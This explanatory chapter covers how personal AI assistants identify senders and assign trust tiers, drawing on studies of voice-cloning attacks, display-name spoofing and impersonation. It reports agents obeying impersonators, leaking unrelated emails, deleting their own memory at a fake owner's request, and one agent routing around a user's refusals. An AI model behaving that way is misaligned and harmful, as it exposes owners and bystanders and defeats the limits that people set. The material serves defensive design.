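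An attacker may need far less than 20 minutes of speech. In *From One Stolen Utterance*, Wang, Chen and colleagues used a single sample of under 15 seconds from each victim to attack two commercial smart speakers, the Amazon Echo Dot and Alibaba's Tmall Genie. Eighteen volunteers enrolled their voices. The researchers then played clones of those voices from a laptop a metre away and tried to make each device recognise the clone as its owner, reveal private information and buy something.

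| Device | Cloning tool | Recognised as owner | Revealed private information | Made a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo Dot | XTTS | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Echo Dot | VALL-E X | 78% | 56% | 39% |
| Tmall Genie | XTTS | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tmall Genie | VALL-E X | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The percentages fit one attempt per volunteer for each task, so 83% means 15 out of 18. The sample is small, but the results are too lopsided to be chance. Amazon and Alibaba both acknowledged the weakness, and Alibaba worked with the researchers on countermeasures, so newer devices may resist the attack better. Wang and colleagues didn't test Google's speakers. The attack requires a loudspeaker close enough for the device to hear, which makes it harder for Colin than for a guest.

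Repeated attempts help the attacker. The better of two cloning tools got past a bank app's voice check in 45% of attempts, but it succeeded for 69% of the volunteers within three attempts. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the figure would have been about 84%, so some voices were probably harder to clone than others. The bank also used other checks, which the researchers didn't try to defeat.

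Another defence is software that detects synthetic speech. Hong and colleagues trained a detector that had an equal error rate of 0.83% on clones from tools it had seen in training, which is the error rate at the setting where it misses clones as often as it rejects real people. On speech from eight unfamiliar tools, the rate was 24.84%. Background noise raised it from 0.83% to 16.24%, but training on noisy recordings brought it back down to 2.55%. Developers can therefore prepare a detector for background noise, but an attacker can always choose a cloning tool released after the detector.

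People aren't a very reliable check either. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners whether pairs of recordings were of the same person, and collected 124,876 judgments. Listeners matched a clone to the real speaker in 59% of responses, and matched two real recordings of the same person in only 69%. Tang and Groh suggest that software trained on human judgments could flag clones that sound wrong to people. It might catch some, but software that copied these listeners would also reject the real Nora nearly a third of the time. However, most of the judgments came from people who didn't recognise the speaker, and Sam would probably do better with Nora's voice.

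A voice profile is good enough for choosing whose playlist to play, but it shouldn't be enough to approve a payment.

### Display names and fixed IDs

In text channels, the most important distinction is between a display name and a fixed sender ID. On Discord, a chat service, anyone can change their display name at any time, but their user ID stays the same for the life of the account. However, people think in names, so when Nora lists who may write to her assistant, typing "Sam" is much more natural than typing a long number.

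OpenClaw had this mistake on several channels. Versions before 2026.5.7 could check Discord senders against the allowlist by display name instead of user ID, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-53849*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Anyone with a Discord account could therefore gain access to the agent by taking an approved person's name. OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), published in June in an open database of software flaws, rates its severity 8.6, or "high". OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* describes the same error in the Slack connection.

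The error on Matrix, a network of independently run chat servers, was slightly different. A Matrix address has a local part and a server, so @nora:home.example and @nora:other.example can belong to two different people. OSV's *CVE-2026-28471* (2026) records that OpenClaw's Matrix plugin could accept a matching display name, or a matching local part from the wrong server. The local part alone can be as easy for someone else to obtain as a display name. The developers fixed this in version 2026.2.2, but the Discord error lasted until 2026.5.7, about three months later, judging by the version numbers.

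OpenClaw now turns name matching off by default on Discord and recommends stable IDs. The setting that turns it back on has a name beginning with "dangerously", and the documentation reserves it for emergencies. These errors were in ordinary code, and once the developers had found them, simply comparing IDs was enough to fix them. Getting a reliable comparison is harder when the language model has to make it.

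### How agents judged the people who wrote to them

*Agents of Chaos*, the February 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues, put its six OpenClaw agents in that position. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5 and shared one Discord server. Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. Each agent also had its own email account.

In case study 2, researchers asked the agents Doug and Mira to list, create and transfer files, run commands and reveal what was in documents. The researchers had no authority over the agents and did not pretend to be their owner, Andy. The agents did most of what was asked without involving Andy, even when a request had no clear purpose and did not benefit him. They mainly refused requests that looked suspicious, such as one to hand over their configuration files. Doug also refused to arrange a meeting with Andy, but gave away Andy's private email address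 in the process.

A researcher asked Ash for help with some lost emails. He rejected each solution it offered, accused it of breaching privacy and insisted that the matter was urgent. He then asked for a table of all the emails since the previous day. Ash gave him 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to him. It later gave him the full text of nine unrelated emails.

Better identification wouldn't have prevented any of this, because the agents had no reason to think they were dealing with their owners. They judged whether a request looked harmful and paid little attention to whether the person was entitled to make it. Such judgments are also inconsistent. When another researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied, although both ran on the same model. After they later discussed it, Mira adopted Doug's stricter policy.

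Case study 8 involved impersonation. A researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused, stopped cooperating and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID didn't match the name and refused again.

The researcher then opened a new private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". This time, Ash accepted the false identity. It began preparing to shut itself down when asked, and it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of people it had dealt with. The researcher was able to rename the agent and reassign administrative access to it.

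The researcher's user ID was the same in both channels, but the conversation history available to the model was different. The shared channel's history included the earlier requests and Ash's refusals, so a "Chris" with the wrong ID stood out. Ash's suspicion existed only in that history, and the private channel started with an empty one. Ash therefore relied on the display name and the tone of the messages, which are among the weakest kinds of evidence.

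Shapira and colleagues propose putting the owner's fixed user ID in the agent's system instructions, next to the display name. The model receives these instructions in every conversation, so it could always compare a sender's ID with the owner's. They call this a partial remedy, because it relies on Discord's IDs and an agent may also work in places that have no stable equivalent. The model might also skip the comparison under pressure. It is safer for the gateway to compare the IDs in code and pass the result to the model, provided the code uses the right field.

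Neither case shows how often an agent would fail in this way. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, so case 8 is not direct evidence about Claude, and the makers of both models have since released newer ones. But Ash had shown in the first channel that it could tell a name from an ID, and a more capable model would also have started the private conversation without that channel's history.

### When the model sets its own identity test

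A model that has no evidence about a sender can still be persuaded to produce something that resembles evidence. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five chat models that the user had helped to develop them, and all five rejected the bare claim. Abbas and Xu then asked the models to write ten questions that only a real developer could answer and to give a verdict on the claim.

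Claude declined, saying it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT wrote some questions but said the answers could only show knowledge, and concluded "cannot verify". Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote questions, read detailed answers that the researchers had prepared with help from public documentation, and declared the user verified. Llama 3.2 also declared the user verified.

Abbas and Xu report one outcome for each model, with no repeat trials, so three out of five is a count of single conversations. It doesn't show how likely Qwen is to make the same mistake in another conversation. They also don't specify which versions of ChatGPT and Claude they used.

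Their explanation of the error doesn't depend on a rate. They write M for the model, U for the user, R for the claimed role, Q for the questions and A for the answers:

M(R) → Q, then U(Q) → A, then M(Q, A) → "verified"

The same model writes the test, grades it and states who the person is. The only outside input is the user's answers, and harder questions wouldn't help, because the user could get the answers from a document, a colleague or another model. Abbas and Xu call this conversational false authentication, in which a model treats an identity as established when no trusted source has established it.

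They distinguish this from an actual increase in authority. When they asked Qwen and Mistral whether the verdict unlocked any new information, tools or permissions, both answered no. Llama claimed that it could see hidden details of the system it was running on, some of which didn't match the researchers' Windows computer, but it still refused to reveal server names, keys or other secrets. The answers from Qwen and Mistral are rather weak evidence, since the models only described what they would do and no tools were involved. The distinction itself is sound, because a mistaken "welcome back" does no damage if a separate program decides who may spend money.

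Verifying identity by quiz could do damage in an assistant that writes its own notes. Suppose Imran persuades Nora's assistant to quiz him about her, and he passes. The assistant then records "user verified as Nora" in its memory. In the next conversation, the model treats that line as an established fact, with no sign that it came from a quiz. Abbas and Xu recommend that every identity record include its issuer, the strength of the proof and an expiry date, and that nothing the model writes be able to create or upgrade these records.

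Nora's assistant knows far more about her than a chat model knows about its developers, but a quiz about her life still wouldn't reliably identify her, because other people may know the answers. The assistant could ask what she ordered for dinner on Tuesday and check the answer against a receipt in her inbox, but Sam was at the dinner, and anyone who has read her mail has seen the receipt.

### Whether better models would solve this

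Better models do help when they already have the evidence. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) had one simulated agent try to extract a third person's private information from another agent, the defender. They scored each conversation from 0%, if nothing leaked, to 100%, if everything leaked in the defender's first action. With basic instructions, GPT-4.1 mini averaged 31.2% as the defender, and the larger GPT-4.1 averaged 16.5%.

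Zhang and Yang then used a model to search for stronger attacks and defences. One defence required explicit consent from the person the information was about. In the attack that emerged against it, the attacker wrote from its own account, pretended to be that person and gave the consent itself. This raised the average score across five scenarios from 2.5% to 42.2%. The defender could see the sender's address, and Zhang and Yang remark that the trick would never work on a human. New instructions that made the defender verify the sender at each step cut the score to 7.1%. With GPT-4.1 defending, the same attack scored 6.8% before the new instructions and zero after them.

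A stronger model and clearer rules each reduced the problem, and together they removed it in those five scenarios. But in a small trial outside simulation, using GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's Atlas browser and a real Outlook account, the impersonation worked three times out of five. The direction is still encouraging, and later models will probably get better at reading a sender's address.

However carefully a model reads a request, it cannot identify the sender if its input lacks that information. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes a flaw in the way OpenClaw passed messages between agents. Model providers' interfaces expected strictly alternating turns from a user and an assistant, so OpenClaw stored a message from another agent as an ordinary user message. Someone who had manipulated one agent could use it to send instructions to another, and the second model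 could not distinguish them from something the user had typed. The developers fixed the flaw by attaching a label that gives the model evidence of the message's origin.

A stolen account creates the same difficulty. If Colin controls Nora's Telegram account and imitates her well, his request to pay the plumber may be identical to hers in every detail that reaches the model, in which case the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1. The model can then use only how common stolen accounts are and how odd the request is. A good model might detect that Nora has never used this plumber or that she is usually asleep at four in the morning. These clues help, but Colin can avoid many of them by reading her old messages, and Nora will sometimes have an emergency at that hour.

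The model can also look for evidence, and better models should be better at knowing when to do so. It also matters where they look. In case study 15 of *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be Andy and warning that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly recognised the email as likely manipulation. They then asked for confirmation on Discord, where Andy's account replied that he was still himself, and they took that as proof. If the warning had been true, the impostor would have sent the same reply. The agents also reassured each other, although both were relying on the same account.

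When the researcher offered other proof, including a photograph, Doug objected that accepting it would let the researcher define what counted as proof. Doug's reasoning was good, but the agents still had no independent way to check. Nora can give her assistant an independent check by registering a second contact route, such as a separate device, while she still controls the first.

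## Defining trust tiers and assigning them to people

After the assistant confirms that a message comes from Sam, it must still determine what Sam may have it do. If Nora set permissions separately for each person and action, ten people and fifty actions would require five hundred decisions. With tiers, she puts each person into one of a few groups, the software sorts actions by how much harm they could do, and a rule determines which actions each group may request.

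### Four tiers of people

| Tier | Who belongs there | In Nora's case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stranger: anyone the owner hasn't listed | Colin |
| 1 | Approved contact | Imran |
| 2 | Household member | Sam |
| 3 | Owner | Nora |

The order reflects how much Nora will risk at a person's request, which has little to do with how fond she is of them. If her mother lives abroad and tends to believe phone scammers, she probably belongs in tier 1. Tiers can expire, like grants, so the plumber could have tier 1 for a day.

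Some workplaces already sort people this way. According to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*, the built-in roles of Member, Admin and Owner determine what each person in a ChatGPT workspace can administer. Separate custom roles control which features each member can use. A household could copy this separation. Sam's tier would let him unlock the door, but only Nora could decide who else may unlock it.

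### Ranking actions by reversibility and reach

Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, sorts an agent's tool calls into four classes by risk. The classes are for STEPGATE, a system in which a small language model on the user's device handles the agent's easy steps and passes the difficult ones to a larger model. STEPGATE requires more confidence before it lets the small model take a risky step.

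| Class | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Reads without changing anything | Searching the calendar |
| R1 | Makes a reversible change with little effect | Drafting an email; adding a private calendar entry |
| R2 | Makes a change that outsiders can see, or that affects money or privacy | Emailing an outsider; moving a meeting and notifying the attendees |
| R3 | Destroys something or is hard to reverse | Permanently deleting a file; deleting a recurring event |

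The class depends on whether someone can undo the call and how far its effects reach. It applies to the whole call, including the details the model fills in, so calls to the same tool can fall into different classes. For example, a narrow search may be R0, while a bulk export with the same tool ranks higher.

Younesi calls the classes research annotations, not a security standard, and the experiments give little reason to treat them as one. In a test of 52 single steps, STEPGATE took two wrong actions of class R2 or above with the risk information and three without it. It completed 82.7% of the tasks either way, and none of them included an R3 action. Still, it makes sense to consider an action's reversibility and reach before allowing someone else's request.

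Younesi's examples cover only calendars, email, files and search, so the scale has to be extended somewhat to fit Nora's house. A payment affects money, so it is at least R2, though a transfer to a fraudster that the bank can't recall is closer to R3. Unlocking the front door is also hard to classify, because Nora can lock it again but can't undo whatever a visitor did in the meantime. The calculations below count both payments and unlocking the door as R2.

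### Combining the tiers with evidence of identity

The following rule is only an illustration and doesn't come from any product or standard. It gives the evidence of identity a strength from 0 to 3:

- 0: a display name, or a claim in the text
- 1: a voice match
- 2: a fixed sender ID, or a signed-in session
- 3: a fresh passkey signature for this request

The assistant takes the lower of the person's tier and the strength of the evidence, and allows the action if its risk class is no higher:

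effective tier = min(person's tier, strength of evidence)

allow the action if risk class ≤ effective tier

| Request | Person's tier | Evidence | Effective tier | Risk class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora asks on Telegram to pay the plumber | 3 | 2 | 2 | R2 | Allowed |
| Sam asks on Telegram to unlock the door | 2 | 2 | 2 | R2 | Allowed |
| Imran asks on Telegram for a private calendar entry | 1 | 2 | 1 | R1 | Allowed |
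| Imran asks on Telegram to unlock the door | 1 | 2 | 1 | R2 | Refused |
| Colin asks from his own Telegram account to unlock the door | 0 | 2 | 0 | R2 | Refused |
| Colin emails from a new address, claims to be Nora and asks for the door | 3, as claimed | 0 | 0 | R2 | Refused |

Taking the lower number is better than averaging, because a high number can make up for a low one in an average. Colin's claim to be Nora would average (3 + 0) / 2 = 1.5, enough for any R1 change, whereas the lower number is 0. Taking the lower number also means that Imran gains nothing by proving more thoroughly that he is Imran.

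### Asking the owner for stronger proof

Nora is cooking and tells the kitchen speaker to pay the plumber £140. The speaker matches her voice, which counts as strength 1, so her effective tier is min(3, 1) = 1. The payment is R2, and the rule doesn't allow it.

A flat refusal would be annoying, because Nora is entitled to make the payment and only the evidence falls short. The assistant should therefore run a step-up check by sending the payee and amount to her phone, where she approves them with her passkey. Her effective tier for this request is now min(3, 3) = 3, and the payment goes through.

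The assistant can choose between a step-up check and a refusal by comparing the action with the person's own tier. If the tier covers the action, better evidence of the person's identity will help. Imran's tier doesn't cover unlocking the door, so more proof of his identity won't help. The assistant can either refuse him or pass the request to Nora. If she approves it, it becomes her request.

The check should go to a device that Nora registered earlier. A spoken PIN would be a bad choice in a kitchen, since everyone there would hear it. The stronger evidence should count only for the payment she approved, or a guest who spoke next would inherit her tier. A prompt on her phone would also alert Nora if somebody at home tried to spend her money while she was at work.

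### A stranger reads the calendar

Colin asks the assistant what Nora is doing on Thursday. His effective tier is 0, and searching the calendar is R0. Since 0 ≤ 0, the rule allows it, and Colin learns that she is away until Sunday.

Younesi's scale mostly measures what a call changes. A search changes nothing, so it ranks low, although a bulk export would rank higher. The scale is adequate for choosing between two models that work for the same user, but it is dangerous for choosing between people, because a burglar could learn enough from one narrow question.

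The rule needs a second scale, for confidentiality:

| Class | Information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Public | The weather |
| C1 | Limited | Whether Nora is free at a given time |
| C2 | Private | The details of her appointments; her home address |
| C3 | Most sensitive | Medical letters; bank statements; passwords |

The assistant now allows a request only if neither class exceeds the effective tier:

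risk class ≤ effective tier, and confidentiality class ≤ effective tier

Colin's question is R0 but C2, so the assistant refuses to answer it. Imran can find out whether Nora is free on Thursday, but not what she is doing. Sam can see her appointments. He can't see her doctor's letter, which is C3, even when the assistant is certain he is Sam.

On the second scale, the assistant also has to apply the confidentiality limit to everyone who will receive the answer, not just the person asking. If Nora asks the kitchen speaker to read the doctor's letter, a passkey signature will prove that she wants to hear it, but her dinner guests will hear it too. The assistant could send the letter to her phone instead.

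Even the repaired rule lets Sam pay the plumber from Nora's account, because he has an effective tier of 2 and a payment is R2. Moving payments to R3 would stop him, but then Nora would need her passkey to pay even a parking ticket. A single tier number can't separate access to the door from access to the money. It would be better to give each person a scope, as a delegation does, and use the tier as an upper limit within it. Sam's scope might be the door and the weekly shop.

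### Trust in the person and trust in the data

The illustrative rule allows an action if its risk stays within the trust behind the request. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, propose a condition that looks similar, but the trust in it is trust in the agent and its data. They write T_B for trust in what the agent believes, T_I for trust in what it intends to do, R_P for how destructive the action could be, and θ for the safety margin:

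(T_B × T_I) / R_P ≥ θ

The system uses two thresholds for the ratio. At or above the higher one, the agent acts by itself. Between the two, the system warns the user and asks for confirmation. Below the lower one, it blocks the action and raises an alert.

Suppose Nora asks the assistant to pay the plumber, and the only account number it has comes from an email that anyone could have sent. With invented values of 0.5 for T_B, 0.9 for T_I and 0.6 for R_P, the ratio (T_B × T_I) / R_P is 0.75. If the lower threshold is 1, the system blocks the payment. If the assistant takes the account number from Nora's saved payees instead, T_B might be 0.9, which raises the ratio to 1.35, and with an upper threshold of 1.2 the payment goes through.

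The tier rule would allow both payments because Nora asked for both. But the ratio could allow Imran's request to unlock the door if the assistant understood the situation and had a sound plan for opening it, since neither value reflects Imran's lack of authority. An assistant therefore needs both kinds of check.

Shi and colleagues multiply trust values, so small doubts add up, and two values of 0.8 give 0.64. Tiers can't be multiplied this way because they are only ranks, and a person in tier 2 isn't twice as trustworthy as one in tier 1. But the ratios between trust values are more informative than ranks only if the values come from real measurements, and trust in a model's beliefs has no obvious unit.

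Shi and colleagues also argue that fixed permissions can't make an agent safe. They prove that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break a fixed set of permissions. They imagine an agent that runs some computation and takes a forbidden action only if the computation finishes. A program that could decide this for every agent could also determine whether any computation finishes, which mathematicians have long known to be impossible.

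The proof is sound, but it concerns predicting an agent's behaviour. A gateway can refuse a request to unlock the door when the agent makes it, without predicting anything. The paper's example of an agent that may read email is a more serious problem for tiers. The agent can use the same permission to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links, and a tier that merely lets it read email allows both.

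### Limits above the owner

Tier 3 is the highest tier on Nora's list, but it doesn't let her lift the provider's limits. When ChatGPT wants to do something in a connected app, the user can typically decline, allow the action once, or allow it along with future low-risk actions on the same account. Some personal accounts also have an "Always allow" option. According to OpenAI, a saved approval doesn't override workspace restrictions or safety protections, and "Always allow" isn't available for actions that need additional safety review.

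Providers also train their models to rank the sources of their instructions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, distinguishes Anthropic, operators (businesses or people who build on the model) and users. Claude is meant to trust them in roughly that order. The order isn't strict, because operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts root rules, which nobody can override, at the top. OpenAI's system-level instructions come next, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and finally default guidelines, which users can change.

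In these orders, Nora is a user when she uses a dot, but she is in the operator's position when she uses OpenClaw, because she writes the standing instructions herself. Neither order has a separate level for household members or colleagues, so a model would by default treat both Sam and Imran as users. Nora has to distinguish between them in her own settings. The next section covers whether a model then follows those settings.

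An assistant can give users some latitude based on what they say about themselves. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude might say more about maximum medication doses if it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, while bearing in mind that people also pose as doctors. It should scrutinize requests to unlock a behavior more than requests to be more careful. This makes sense in a household too. If someone in the kitchen says "I'm Nora, stop reading my mail aloud", the assistant can stop without verifying the claim, because a false one would do Nora very little harm.

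### Access by age and verified identity

Providers also sort their customers into tiers. ChatGPT had a minimum age of 13 when OpenAI introduced parental controls, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting parental controls starting today*. A parent invites the teenager to link accounts. The teenager's account then gets stronger safeguards, and the parent can adjust its features and set limits. Dots on personal plans are for adults, so a fifteen-year-old may be able to use ChatGPT but can't have a personal dot.

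Verifying someone's identity can also give them more access. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anybody can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement. Nora can't give herself that access by changing a setting, even if her assistant has confirmed her identity.

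The best argument for limits of this kind is that an assistant can harm people other than its owner. Nora can accept a risk to her own bank account, but not on behalf of strangers whose computers her assistant might attack. The limits also help her if Colin takes over her account, because he may gain everything her tier allows but can't switch off a safeguard that she couldn't.

The objection is that such an assistant isn't fully hers. The provider can change the limits without asking her, and it may refuse a request without giving a useful reason. Checking her identity or profession requires her to hand over more personal information, and a capable researcher without a suitable employer may not qualify. It is also uncomfortable that a company whose interests differ from hers has final control over a program that reads all her mail.

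The objection is strongest where only Nora bears the risk. If she wants an assistant that swears, or one that pays small bills without asking, the provider has little reason to stop her, though it would be sensible to require a step-up check before she changes the payment setting. The objection is much weaker where other people would be harmed. Nora could also run OpenClaw with a model downloaded to her own machine. This would free her from a provider's later changes, but Colin would face fewer obstacles if he got into the machine.

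### How owners set limits in practice

Owners can choose what their dot may do on its own. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a feature called Custom Rules for setting these preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. Owners can also pause a dot at any time. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* suggests a possible boundary by contrasting an assistant that finds a better deal on an internet bill with one that signs the user up to a new provider. On Younesi's scale, finding the deal is R0, and signing up is at least R2, or R3 if the contract is hard to cancel.

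Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sorts actions into tiers by type of tool, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. In manual mode, it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode by default, so many developers will begin with a model making decisions they used to make themselves.

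These settings control what the agent may do for its owner. They don't give Sam and Imran different tiers, so Nora would also need something like OpenClaw's allowlists and roles.

Tool makers turned to automatic review largely because people approve nearly everything. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report on a one-week sample from the command-line version of Kiro, another coding tool. Prompts appeared for 15.8% of tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of them, which means they refused about five in every thousand calls. In 13.4% of sessions, users had turned the prompts off from the start.

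A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because a careful person will approve nearly all the requests if nearly all are harmless. But anyone who has to find five bad requests among 158 is likely to get careless, and Anthropic reports that people do stop paying close attention. Kiro's new feature has a language model approve routine requests, block those it judges unsafe and ask the user about the rest, much like the three outcomes in Shi and colleagues' condition.

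### What people say they would allow

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. The table gives some answers from the 107 who responded to the questions about permissions.

| Request or condition | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Agent runs in a controlled or isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
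| Access has clear bounds | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Request doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Full administrator access | Would never grant | 56.1% |

These people also seem to use two scales. Almost all of them were more willing to let an agent read than write, yet most would never let it access sensitive data, even though reading the data changes nothing. A rule based only on what an action changes would miss this limit, which is one of their firmest.

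We can't learn much about personal assistants from the answers about email, because the respondents mostly had coding agents in mind. Those can work without anyone's private mail, while Nora's assistant would be of little use to her without it. Salerno and colleagues also recruited volunteers through their own contacts, social media and online communities, so people with strong opinions about permissions may be overrepresented in the sample compared with the profession as a whole.

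Only 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully. A third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after enough similar requests. Because these are self-reports, the true rates of careless approval are probably higher.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. If Nora approves ten payments in a rush before a holiday, her assistant shouldn't infer that she wants it to make every payment without asking. They found refusals similarly ambiguous. After one interviewee turned down several requests from an agent, it stopped asking and carried on by another route. He couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limits he had meant to set. A simple "deny" button can't distinguish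 "don't open this file" from "don't do anything that needs this file."

One experiment suggests that writing rules in advance does not solve the problem of fatigue. Salerno and colleagues summarise a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some had a model review them, and some wrote their own policies about consequences. The policies blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants who could set standing rules mostly chose "ask", which postponed the decisions until the moment of action, and a person explicitly approved most of the overreach. Features like Custom Rules could have the same problem, because a rule that requires Nora's approval helps only if she reads the request.

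### Predicting what an owner would allow

Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to predict the user's answers. Cui, Ding and Bi built a neural network called PATH to do this (*Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, 2026). They imagine an assistant showing each new user a batch of permissions the user will probably want to grant, so that the user can approve them all at once.

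PATH takes into account that some permissions depend on others. An assistant can't place an order unless it may also add items to the cart and use the credit card. The network estimates q, the chance that a user would allow the order given that they allow everything it depends on, and multiplies it by the estimates for the two earlier permissions:

p(order) = q × p(cart) × p(card)

With q = 0.8, p(cart) = 0.9 and p(card) = 0.5, the result is 0.36. It can never exceed the estimate for either earlier permission, so PATH won't recommend letting the assistant place orders while recommending against letting it use the card.

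The multiplication treats the earlier permissions as independent, but they often aren't. Suppose both require access to the shop's website, half of all users allow that access, and those users also allow everything else. The true chance for the order is then 0.5, but the formula gives 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which errs on the side of caution.

Cui and colleagues measured PATH by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen permission that a user granted than to one the user didn't grant. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. PATH reached 0.90 on simulated data and 0.77 on user profiles generated by ChatGPT. For real people, it reached only 0.68, about the same as an older method.

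For the test with real people, Cui and colleagues trained PATH on 150 participants' answers about sharing data with AI agents, plus 500 synthetic participants from ChatGPT, and tested it on 51 other people's answers. They counted only "Yes, always share" as permission. PATH's F1 score, which combines the fraction of its predicted permissions that were correct with the fraction of permissions people actually gave that it found, was 0.41. If those two fractions were equal, about six in ten of its predicted permissions would be wrong.

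That is too inaccurate for granting permissions automatically, though it might be good enough for deciding which ones to suggest first. Predictions may improve if they use more than demographics and general attitudes to AI and privacy. Cui and colleagues plan to add people's histories with their agents, but those histories will include approvals people gave because they were tired or in a hurry.

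PATH also predicts only what an owner would let the assistant do, not which tier Sam or Imran should have. Nora has few enough people to consider that she can assign their tiers herself, and she knows things about them that aren't in the strangers' answers used to train a model.

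## Enforcing the tiers when the assistant acts

Nora has put Imran in tier 1, so he may ask when she is free but may not have the assistant open her front door. Nora can enforce this by putting the rule in the model's prompt and relying on the model to obey it. Alternatively, the gateway can enforce it by checking each action in ordinary code, whatever the model has decided.

### One request under both kinds of rule

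On Thursday, Imran writes on Telegram: "Nora said I could collect the proofs from her hall table. I'm outside, can you open the door?" He may well be telling the truth, but the gateway recognises his Telegram ID whether or not he is.

| Step | Rule in the model's text | Rule in the gateway's code |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model runs | The gateway adds Nora's rule, "Imran may only ask when I'm free", and labels the message as his | The gateway records that this session belongs to Imran, who is in tier 1 |
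| The model reads the message | It weighs the rule against Imran's story | It weighs the story, perhaps without knowing the rule |
| If the model declines | The door stays shut | The door stays shut |
| If the model calls the door tool | The gateway unlocks the door | The gateway compares the action's class, R2, with tier 1 and refuses |

The outcomes differ only in the last row, where the model has made a mistake. With a written rule, Nora can type "don't mention my divorce to anyone from work" in a few seconds, and a good model will understand what counts as a mention, which is very hard to express in code. But Imran can try to talk the model out of following a written rule, which he can't do with code that compares two numbers.

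The code has to track whose request each action serves. If Nora and Imran write in the same session, a call to the door tool could be a response to either of them. It is simpler to give each person a separate session than to have the gateway apply the lowest tier of anyone whose text is in a shared one. Under the lowest-tier rule, one message from Imran would stop Nora from opening her own door from that session.

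Code is also better at stopping actions than at stopping disclosures. If a reply to Imran reveals where Nora is on Thursday, it does so in an ordinary sentence, which is hard for code to detect. The gateway can prevent this more reliably by refusing to fetch her appointment details in Imran's session. That doesn't protect anything the model has already read, such as the owner's profile.

### Ranking instructions with tags

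A model's built-in ranking of roles has no separate places for Sam and Imran. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, propose letting the surrounding software rank instructions while the assistant runs. The software puts a marker with a privilege number around each instruction, and begins the prompt with a rule for using the numbers. For instructions I₁ to I_N with privileges v₁ to v_N, the model receives:

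M ∘ f(I₁, v₁) ∘ f(I₂, v₂) ∘ … ∘ f(I_N, v_N)

Here f adds the markers, M is the rule and ∘ joins pieces of text. In the main version, when two instructions conflict, the one with the lower number takes priority, or the later one if their numbers are equal. In a second version, the higher number takes priority, and developers can leave gaps between the numbers to add levels later.

M also tells the model to follow as many instructions as possible, so the numbers matter only when instructions conflict. If Imran asks the model to open the door and no higher-ranked instruction covers the door, the model should open it. Because ranking people doesn't by itself limit what each person may request, Nora would need a top-ranked rule that forbids anything she hasn't allowed.

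To test whether models can use the numbers, Zhang and colleagues built 853 tasks. In 427 of them, the model writes a short Python program under 12 style instructions, with up to 12 privilege levels. One task asks for a function that calculates hexagonal numbers. The instruction with privilege 1 requires an MIT licence notice, the one with privilege 2 requires an Apache notice, and the one with privilege 10 forbids a notice. Privilege 1 outranks the other two, so the program should carry the MIT notice. Six of the 12 instructions take precedence in each of these tasks, and the model passes only if it follows all six and the program works.

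For the other 426 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 added conflicting instructions to the prompts of 46 real agents. In one, a therapist agent is instructed to share its own experiences of break-ups, but a higher-ranked instruction forbids it from ever sharing personal experiences. These tasks have up to seven privilege levels and an average of about 13 winning instructions. The researchers assigned the privileges at random and didn't disguise any instruction as an attack.

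The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of all tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. For comparison, OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with only two levels, such as protecting the system's instructions from a user who asks for them.

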